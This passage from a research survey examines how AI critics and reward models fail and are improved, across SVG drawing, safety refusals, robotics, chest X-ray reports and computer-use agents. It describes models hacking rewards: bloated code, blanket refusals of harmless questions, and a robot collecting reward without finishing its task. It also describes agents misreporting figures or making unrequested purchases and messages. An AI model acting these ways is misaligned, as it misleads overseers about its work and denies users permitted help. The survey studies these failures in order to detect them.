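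SVG drawing provides several recent examples, because code can change a picture in many ways without improving it. *RULER* (2026) describes a model trained to write SVG icons with a reward that combined CLIP similarity, a predictor of human preferences and an aesthetic score. The aesthetic score rose from 4.42 to 6.21, while a more detailed rating based on a rubric for each drawing fell from 0.395 to 0.262. The model had started covering its icons with dense, overlapping strokes, and the average length of its code grew from 300 to 6,300 tokens. CLIP similarity also fell, although it was part of the reward, because training raised whichever part was easiest to raise.

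*RefineSVG* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a model that redraws images. During reinforcement learning, the model accumulated redundant elements that made the code longer without improving the picture. *RefineSVG* countered this with a reward for efficient code. *Chart2SVG* (2026) likewise penalises long or redundant code, to discourage the model from repeatedly drawing overlapping shapes.

A generator can also go too far the other way. *GVR-Coder* (2026) uses a reward that falls with each visible defect:

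$$r = \frac{\max(0,\ 6 - N)}{6}$$

where $N$ is the number of defects. A simpler drawing has fewer places for defects, so this could teach the generator to leave things out. The system therefore adds a reward for using about as many drawing elements as the correct code does.

Visual-ERM's reward could have the same weakness, even though its critic can report omissions. Suppose the critic lists only one error for a nearly empty chart, "all data missing", at severity 3. A complete chart with two wrong bars could get a total severity of 6, and so a lower reward than the nearly empty one. Liu and colleagues don't report this happening, and the rise in benchmark scores suggests that it was at least uncommon. Giving an empty rendering the worst possible score would be a sensible precaution.

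*Back2Struct* (2026) corrects its DINO similarity score with a baseline, because even a drawing with no content has some similarity to the target. Blank or sparse pictures then score close to zero. It also multiplies the score by zero if the code doesn't render. Visual-ERM's formula instead adds the render check to the visual score, so any code that runs earns at least half of the maximum reward.

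Checking only a picture of the output may also miss whether it works. *WebUIProof* (2026) found that training on visual scores alone improved how web pages looked but didn't ensure that they worked. Training only on functional tests produced pages that worked but looked very plain. Combining the two with a check that the code runs gave the most balanced improvement.

### Rates of reward hacking by reward and model size

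Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice of reward matters. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. There were three rewards:

- **Outcome only.** The reward depends on whether the model refused and whether the question was risky.
- **With a reference answer.** This version also gives credit for using words from a correct answer.
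- **With visual evidence.** This version adds credit for words from a list of things visible in the image. It penalises words that appear in neither the list nor the correct answer.

After training, a much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the answers. It received the image, the risk label and a correct answer, and labelled a response as reward hacking if it refused needlessly, ignored the image or gave a stock reply. These are the shares of responses with that label:

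| Model size | Outcome only | With a reference answer | With visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The outcome-only reward gives 3 points for refusing a risky question and takes away 3 for answering it. For harmless questions, it gives 1.5 points for answering and takes away 1.5 for refusing. Refusing therefore has a higher expected score than answering whenever the chance of risk is above one third. In the training data, 36% of the questions were risky, so a model that always refused would average about +0.12 on this part of the reward, and one that always answered would average about −0.12. A model that could tell the questions apart would score far higher, but refusing everything is easy to learn first.

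A stock refusal scores lower when the reward uses the reference answer, because it shares few words with a helpful reply. Larger models also hacked the reward less, but with the outcome-only reward, the judge still rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses as worse than those from before reinforcement learning. With the reference-answer reward, it rated 26.4% as worse, even though the average response had improved slightly. Adding questions whose risk was unclear made hacking more common at every model size with the reference-answer reward, and raised the smallest model's hacking rate with the outcome-only reward to 48.1%.

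### Telling new failures from old ones

A model might refuse needlessly before any reinforcement learning, so the rates above don't show how many failures the reward caused. Yao and colleagues therefore look separately at responses that earned a higher reward than the earlier model's response to the same question. They call the share of hacking in this group the *newly rewarded failure rate*:

$$\text{NRFR} = P(\text{hacking} \mid r_{\text{after}} > r_{\text{before}})$$

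Suppose 30 of 100 responses are hacks, and 50 of the 100 earned a higher reward than before. If hacks were unrelated to the reward, about 15 of those 50 would be hacks. If 20 of them are hacks instead, the NRFR is 40%, and the gains in reward are concentrated on bad responses. Yao and colleagues found this pattern with the outcome-only and reference-answer rewards, in both their smallest and largest models.

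They conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures, but the NRFR alone doesn't quite establish that. It would still count a response that was a needless refusal before training and a shorter needless refusal with a slightly higher reward afterwards. Counting only responses that were acceptable before training and hacks afterwards would test this directly. The large share of responses that got worse does support their conclusion, at least for the outcome-only reward.

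The NRFR can also serve as a warning during training, because it draws attention to the responses the reward has favoured. The reward curve alone can be misleading. In a test on chart questions, a reward for correct formatting grew 4.7-fold during training, while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold.

### Checking for words or checking the image

Adding visual evidence to the reward made hacking more common at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Each difference is only 7 to 11 of the 320 test responses, so any one of them could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all four going in the same direction.

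The visual evidence was a list of about 19 items per image, which a VLM had written in advance, and a program only looked for matching words. "The dog is chasing the man" and "The man is chasing the dog" get the same credit because they contain the same words. A response can also get credit for naming visible objects that have nothing to do with the question. The penalty can apply to a true statement if the list uses a different word for the same thing.

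Yao and colleagues then replaced the word matching with a VLM that judged whether the image supported the response's main claims. They instructed it to reject stock refusals that just name some objects. This time, adding visual evidence lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

The comparison is less controlled than the paper suggests. The word matching was tested on safety questions and the VLM judge on charts, so the task changed along with the method. The model used as the VLM judge also measured hacking afterwards, so if the generator had learned to exploit one of its weaknesses, the final check would probably miss it. A critic that examines the image is plausibly harder to fool than word matching, but these results may overstate the difference.

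### A robot rewarded for unfinished work

A critic that misses errors can prevent learning altogether. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a VLM to judge from videos whether a simulated robot had completed a task, such as fitting a nut onto a peg. The robot's control program takes the place of the generator here. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. During training, the robot collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

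Their remedy is to improve the critic's instructions before training starts. They take a few successful demonstrations and cut each one off at every possible point, which produces many videos of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second VLM examines the critic's mistakes on these videos and rewrites the instructions, and the system keeps the new version if it scores higher on

$$\text{share of unfinished attempts rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished attempts accepted}$$

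The weights reflect how much more harm false successes do. But they also give a critic that rejects everything a score of 1.00, just below the maximum of 1.01. The search can get stuck on such a critic, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it several times from different starting points and with different VLMs, then keep the best result.

The new instructions improved learning in several simulated tasks, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot using only the VLM's rewards. However, all the unfinished attempts come from demonstrations that were going well. During training, a robot may reach odd positions that no demonstration contains, and the critic could still mistake one of those for success.

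### Stronger critics, separate critics and human checks

A stronger critic makes fewer mistakes for the generator to exploit, but a critic that was good enough at the start of training may not be later, when the generator's remaining errors are harder to spot. Combining several rewards can help if they have different weaknesses. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that image generators trained on various rewards all learned to produce unrealistic artefacts that scored highly, and that adding a reward that penalises artefacts reduced this. But adding scores isn't enough if one of them is much easier to raise, as *RULER*'s icons show.

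A second critic not used in training can reveal when the reward has stopped tracking quality. *ViCo* (2026), which trains a model to redraw charts, continued training for twice the usual length and regularly had GPT-4o judge the results. The reward and GPT-4o's scores rose together, and visual quality slipped only slightly after 1,500 steps, from 3.6 to 3.5. This is good evidence against severe reward hacking, though GPT-4o could miss the same errors as the reward. The second critic should therefore work as differently from the reward as possible and share no components with it, unlike the detector-based critic in Bhatnagar's comparison, which did share one.

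People are the best check on errors that several models share. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) compared a VLM's judgments with people's at three stages of training. They agreed on 100% of the original model's outputs, 88.2% after fine-tuning on examples and 88.7% after reinforcement learning. The first figure may only mean that the original model's failures were obvious. The last two are more informative, because reward hacking during reinforcement learning should have reduced agreement, and agreement didn't fall. These rates don't show how often the VLM accepted animations that people rejected, because they combine missed errors with false alarms.

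Random samples can miss a rare exploit. If 1% of outputs exploit the critic, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none. Reviewers should focus on outputs whose reward has risen most since training began, and on unusual ones, such as very long programs or nearly empty pictures. They should also check some random outputs, because an exploit may not look unusual.

### Updating the critic during training

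Once people have found an exploit, the developer can add examples of it to the critic's training data and update the critic. For Visual-ERM, part of this would be easy to automate. Its training data already includes mistakes by Qwen3-VL-8B, so the developer could collect new mistakes from the improved generator and have GPT-5-mini label them. Someone would need to check the labels, however, because GPT-5-mini could overlook the exploit again.

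A discriminator, as in a GAN, learns continuously without new labels, so a generator can't rely for long on an exploit that the discriminator can learn to recognise. But the discriminator learns to tell generated outputs from references, whether or not those outputs are correct. As more of the generator's outputs become correct, the discriminator may have to distinguish them by length, phrasing or the references' typical style. The generator can then raise its reward by imitating that style. For a chart, it might copy the usual fonts and colours while leaving a bar wrong.

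Changing the critic also makes scores from different stages of training hard to compare. A rising reward could mean that the generator has improved or that the critic has become more lenient. Training can also cycle, with the generator returning to an old exploit once the critic no longer detects it.

Using a single model as both generator and critic is also risky because training it to answer can make it a worse judge, as it did for LLaVA-Critic-R1. Periodic updates to a separate critic seem safer than continuous ones. The developer can keep examples of old exploits in the training data and test each new critic on the same set of human-labelled outputs before using it as a reward. That set should include many correct outputs, since a critic that has learned to recognise an exploit may also start rejecting good work that resembles it.

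## Critics for radiology reports and computer-use agents

Most of the critics described so far check photographs or charts, where a mistake usually does little harm. A wrong chest X-ray report can delay treatment, and an agent that operates a computer can buy the wrong product and report success. Researchers in both fields have built critics for much narrower questions than "what is wrong with this output?"

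### Altering true X-ray reports

VLMs can draft chest X-ray reports when no radiologist is immediately available, for instance in an emergency room. In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to check each finding in these drafts against the X-ray.

A program first turns each sentence into a short standard entry, which the critic reads instead. For example, "moderate pulmonary edema on the right" (fluid in the right lung) becomes "yes, pulmonary edema, right lung". This makes differences in writing style matter less, but the entry drops "moderate", so the critic can't check severity.

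The training data starts from real reports. For each true finding, another program draws a box around the matching region of the X-ray. Mahmood and colleagues then made false versions in three ways:

- **Reversal.** "Edema" becomes "no edema".
- **Relocation.** The edema moves to a place where it occurs in another patient.
- **Substitution.** A finding that the report doesn't mention, such as a lung cyst, replaces the edema, in a place where cysts occur.

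The largest dataset has 1.6 million true findings and 27 million false ones. As with other datasets of inserted errors, the mix of errors may differ from the mix that generators produce.

The critic receives the X-ray and one finding, and predicts whether the finding is real and where it is. Training moves the X-ray's vector closer to the vectors of its true findings and away from those of false ones. A small network then uses these vectors to predict the verdict and a bounding box. If a draft report places edema in the left lung but the predicted box is in the right lung, the system can flag the location as wrong even though the patient has edema.

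| Test data | Correct verdicts | Always answering "false" (estimate) | Overlap with the true box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome | 92% | 85% | 0.54 |
| MS-CXR | 94% | 92% | 0.53 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 92% | 87% | 0.57 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90% | 73% | 0.49 |

The estimates assume that the test data has the same proportion of false findings as each whole dataset. If so, the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, especially on MS-CXR. Separate figures for missed errors and false alarms would settle the matter, but Mahmood and colleagues don't report them. They also don't report a test without the X-ray. Because substitution picks findings at random, a critic could do fairly well without the image by learning which findings are rare.

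The boxes are useful but rough. Two equal-sized boxes with an intersection over union of 0.5 share two thirds of their area, which is enough to tell one lung from the other but perhaps not to locate a small fracture.

### The concordance of 0.997

Mahmood and colleagues also checked reports from seven real generators. They gave each report an error score that rises when the critic rejects findings or when the stated locations don't match the predicted boxes. Then they calculated the score again, using the verified findings and locations instead of the critic's predictions. The two sets of scores had a concordance of 0.997:

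$$\text{concordance} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (x-y)^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

Here $x$ is the critic's score, $y$ is the score from the verified findings, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are their means and variances. The result is 1 only if every $x$ equals its $y$, so it is stricter than an ordinary correlation.

However, each $x$ and $y$ is an average over all the images in a dataset. Seven generators and four datasets make 28 pairs of averages, and recalculating the concordance from these pairs gives 0.997. The concordance therefore measures how well the critic estimates a generator's overall error level. The critic does this very well, with averages that differ from the verified ones by at most 0.022. It ranks the seven generators correctly on three datasets, with one swap on the fourth.

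A critic can have high concordance and still be wrong about individual findings, because missed errors and false alarms can cancel out. Suppose 40 of 100 findings are wrong, and the critic flags 30 of them along with 10 correct ones. Its estimated error rate of 40% is exactly right, but it misses a quarter of the errors, and a quarter of its flags are false alarms. A hospital choosing between generators could use such a critic, but a doctor reading one patient's report needs to know how often individual flags are right.

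### Checking a statement against the written report

After a radiologist has written a report, an AI system may make statements about the patient and cite a medical reference. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) tested 43 critics that should accept such a statement only if the report agrees with it and the cited text supports it. None of the critics receives the X-ray, so they are not visual critics.

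For example, a reference sentence about a normal heart may support "cardiomegaly is absent" (the heart is not enlarged), but the statement is wrong for a patient whose report describes an enlarged heart. The researchers' training method, BRACE, uses pairs of examples in which only the report changes, making the statement right in one and wrong in the other. It also includes statements that agree with the report but have an irrelevant citation.

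They set each critic's threshold to accept 90% of the correct test examples, then tried it on statements from AI-altered reports:

| Critics | Accepted although the report contradicts them | Accepted although the citation doesn't support them |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with BRACE | 23.9% | 16.9% |
| Trained without contradicted examples | 83.0% | – |
| General language models, prompted only | 22.6–38.3% | 83.0% |

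The general models mostly checked the report and ignored the citation, although their prompt told them to check both. The critics trained without contradicted examples mostly checked the citation and ignored the report. An overall score can hide this problem. For example, a simple word-counting program that never received the report had an AUROC of 0.966 on the main test set, higher than any of the general models.

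The trained critics also rejected many correct statements when the citations came from articles kept out of training. They accepted only 18% to 73% of the statements that agreed with the report. Some of these rejections may be reasonable, because the two radiologists in the study often disagreed about whether a sentence supported a finding.

This design can catch a bad citation, which Mahmood and colleagues' critic can't. But if the radiologist made a mistake, a critic that relies on the report will accept statements that repeat the mistake and reject statements that correct it.

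### Missed findings

When a report misses a finding, the critic has no phrase to check and must search the image for what the report left out, which is much easier with a fixed list of possible findings.

In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) use an image classifier to score each X-ray for nine findings. A small language model called RAD-LINTER then compares the scores with the report. A finding that scores 0.6 or more counts as an omission if the report denies or doesn't mention it, and one that scores 0.2 or less counts as a contradiction if the report asserts it.

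RAD-LINTER judged 98.5% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that searches for keywords and words such as "no" and "possible". On omissions, the keyword program was just as good (98.2% against 97.4%), because spotting an omission is fairly easy once the critic has a reliable score for each finding. The language model's advantage came from interpreting the wording of findings that the report does discuss.

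However, the scores may not be reliable. Cheng and colleagues paired reports with scores from other patients and treated the scores as correct, so the 97.4% figure doesn't measure how many real omissions the system would catch. If the classifier overlooks a finding, RAD-LINTER will usually overlook it too.

Reading the image can be by far the hardest part of checking a report. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026), a VLM filled in a checklist of 12 findings from each X-ray, and a separate checker used the checklist to judge a sentence that the VLM hadn't seen. The test used pairs of X-rays whose labels differed in only one finding, so the sentence was right for only one of them.

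After reinforcement learning, a simple rule applied to the checklist accepted about 62% of the correct sentences and 46% of the wrong ones. This gap of 16 percentage points was up from 3 before training. A VLM that read the sentence first and then reasoned about the X-ray did somewhat better. This resembles the earlier finding that a critic should start from the claims it has to check.

The checkers also differed in how they handled findings that the checklist didn't mention. One language model accepted 1% of the correct statements that such a finding was absent, and another accepted 97%. Developers therefore need to tell the checker what a missing entry means, or make the first model fill in every entry.

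Treating an unmentioned finding as absent is risky because radiologists leave findings out too. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists re-examined X-rays from a public collection. In up to 43.8% of cases, the original report didn't mention an enlarged heart that at least one of them had identified. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues count unmentioned findings as absent, so an AI that correctly reports an enlarged heart could appear to contradict the report. Some of Mahmood and colleagues' substituted findings may also be present but unreported, though probably not many, since most findings are absent from most X-rays.

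Human review doesn't reliably catch omissions either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions.

The three main designs cover different errors:

| Error in the AI's text | Findings checked against the X-ray | Statements checked against the report and citation | Report checked against classifier scores |
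|---|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | Yes | Yes, if the report is right | Yes, for nine findings |
| Wrong location | Yes | No | No |
| Citation that doesn't support the statement | No | Yes | No |
| Missed finding | No | No | Yes, for nine findings |

### Checking whether an agent did its task

A computer-use agent clicks, types and takes screenshots, then reports that it has finished. The critic has to decide whether the report is true. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic for web tasks, the Universal Verifier, which follows four principles.

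**Criteria should be specific and shouldn't overlap.** A language model writes them from the task alone, before any model sees what the agent did. When one model wrote and scored the criteria together, it tended to fit them to the agent's behaviour. The criteria also must not require anything beyond the task. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, an earlier version included ticket prices and web links, so a successful agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those extras, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

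Keeping the criteria separate prevents one mistake from lowering the score more than once. One agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname and chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the wrong name but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

A critic for computer-use agents should score the process and the outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page may earn full marks for process but still fail on outcome.

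The process score penalises avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product or inventing a fact, but not obstacles, such as a sold-out item or a website that blocks the agent.

A critic should consider every screenshot, because the decisive detail may be visible for only one step and may not appear in the last few screenshots.

### Selecting the relevant screenshots

Sending all the screenshots to a model at once makes a small detail hard to find. The Universal Verifier selects them separately for each criterion:

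1. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
2. The system keeps the highest-rated screenshots for each criterion, for example up to five. Later screenshots win ties because they are more likely to show the current state.
3. A model describes what each selected screenshot shows about the criterion.
4. The critic compares two sets of scores, one based only on the agent's record of its actions and one that includes the screenshots. A difference can reveal a hallucination.
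5. Further checks look for actions the user didn't request and decide whether the task succeeded.

A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 model calls, although many can run at the same time.

The critic compares the agent's claims with this evidence and looks for three kinds of error:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | A screenshot shows a booking calendar, but the agent says there is no booking system |
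| Fabrication | The agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot |
| Omission | Asked for the top ice hockey team in a conference, the agent checks only one of its two divisions |

An omission by a computer-use agent differs from a missed finding in an X-ray report because the agent never opened the page with the missing information. The critic can tell that the search was incomplete, but the screenshots may not contain the right answer.

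A claim can also be acceptable without direct proof. For example, if the agent has looked through a business's pages and found no way to book online, it can report that there is none. This exception should prevent some false alarms.

In one example of a contradiction, an agent was asked to investigate an image-captioning model and its performance. It opened a paper whose abstract reports a 2.8% improvement in CIDEr, a measure of caption similarity, but gave the figure as 6.2% in its answer. The agent had found the right source and the answer looked plausible, so a critic that didn't compare the two numbers would probably have accepted it.

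### Error rates against human labels

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier critics, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, on 140 runs labeled by their own annotators and 106 labeled by outside annotators. A missed error means accepting a failed run, and a false alarm means rejecting a successful one.

| Critic and its model | Missed errors, in-house labels | False alarms, in-house labels | Missed errors, outside labels | False alarms, outside labels |
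|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier misses the fewest errors, even when all three critics use GPT-5.2, so its design seems to help. But it rejects almost a third of successful runs.

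The 1% figure is probably too optimistic, because the developers used the in-house runs to improve the critic over 32 experiments and the annotators followed the developers' own definition of success.

The outside annotators first labeled each run without seeing the critic's verdict, then saw it and could change their labels. The table uses the final labels, which are therefore not independent of the critic. Measured against the initial labels, the critic missed 5% of the errors but rejected 62% of the successful runs.

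This also weakens the claim that the critic agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. Before the annotators saw the verdict, Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.57 between annotators but only 0.39 between the critic and the annotators. The critic's kappa with the annotators rose to 0.63 after they saw the verdict.

Of the 34 outcome judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had accepted an agent's choice of the cheapest suitable Porsche until the critic pointed out a cheaper one in the search results. But people can also believe a confident explanation that is wrong. Having new annotators judge the disputed runs without seeing any verdict would show how often this happened.

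As with preference pairs, false alarms do less harm than missed errors when the critic selects training data. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the Universal Verifier this way, keeping only runs with a process score of at least 0.8. A judge in *CUA-Universe* (2026) is also suited to filtering. Of 480 runs it accepted, human annotators considered 475 fully successful and the other five partly successful.

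### Narrow questions and unexpected errors

A narrow question makes the critic's job easier and its verdict easier to check. A radiologist can look at the box the critic drew around a suspected edema, and a user can compare the 6.2% an agent reported with the screenshot of the abstract. A fixed list of items to check also lets the critic detect omissions. But the critic may miss errors the list doesn't cover, such as a mistake about an unlisted X-ray finding or a purchase the user didn't request.

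Agents cause such side effects often enough to require a separate check. In one example from Rosset and colleagues, the user asked only for a comparison of shipping options for a car part, but the agent also added the part to the shopping cart. No criterion written from the task alone would have covered that.

Side effects are also difficult for newer critics. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record pairs of similar computer tasks, then swapped the instructions to create failures that look like competent work. On the harder tasks, the best critic, GPT-5.5, rejected 90.0% of the failures and accepted 71.8% of the successes. Of the three kinds of failure in the benchmark, critics were worst at identifying unwanted side effects. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, accepted a run that sent a message to the wrong Slack channel.

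Letting the critic choose which screenshots to open doesn't always help. GPT-5.5's average over successes and failures rose from 68.6% to 80.9% when it could inspect the recording with tools, but Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. The software around the models changed too, so the choice of screenshots may not be the only cause.

Where possible, it is better to check what changed on the computer. Awadallah and colleagues built website copies whose databases they control. They compare the database before and after each run, and a language model checks that the intended changes happened and that nothing else changed. An unrequested purchase then appears in the list of changes even if nobody anticipated it. They report that this method makes fewer labelling mistakes than the Universal Verifier.

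A critic with direct access to the result can still miss errors if it checks only a few expected properties. In *SCALECUA* (2026), programs that tested each task's final state agreed with human experts on only 82.5% of 160 runs. Comparing whole databases avoids much of this problem, but developers can't do this on live websites because they have no access to the database. There is no equivalent record of everything an X-ray shows, so a radiologist still has to look for findings that aren't on the critic's list.
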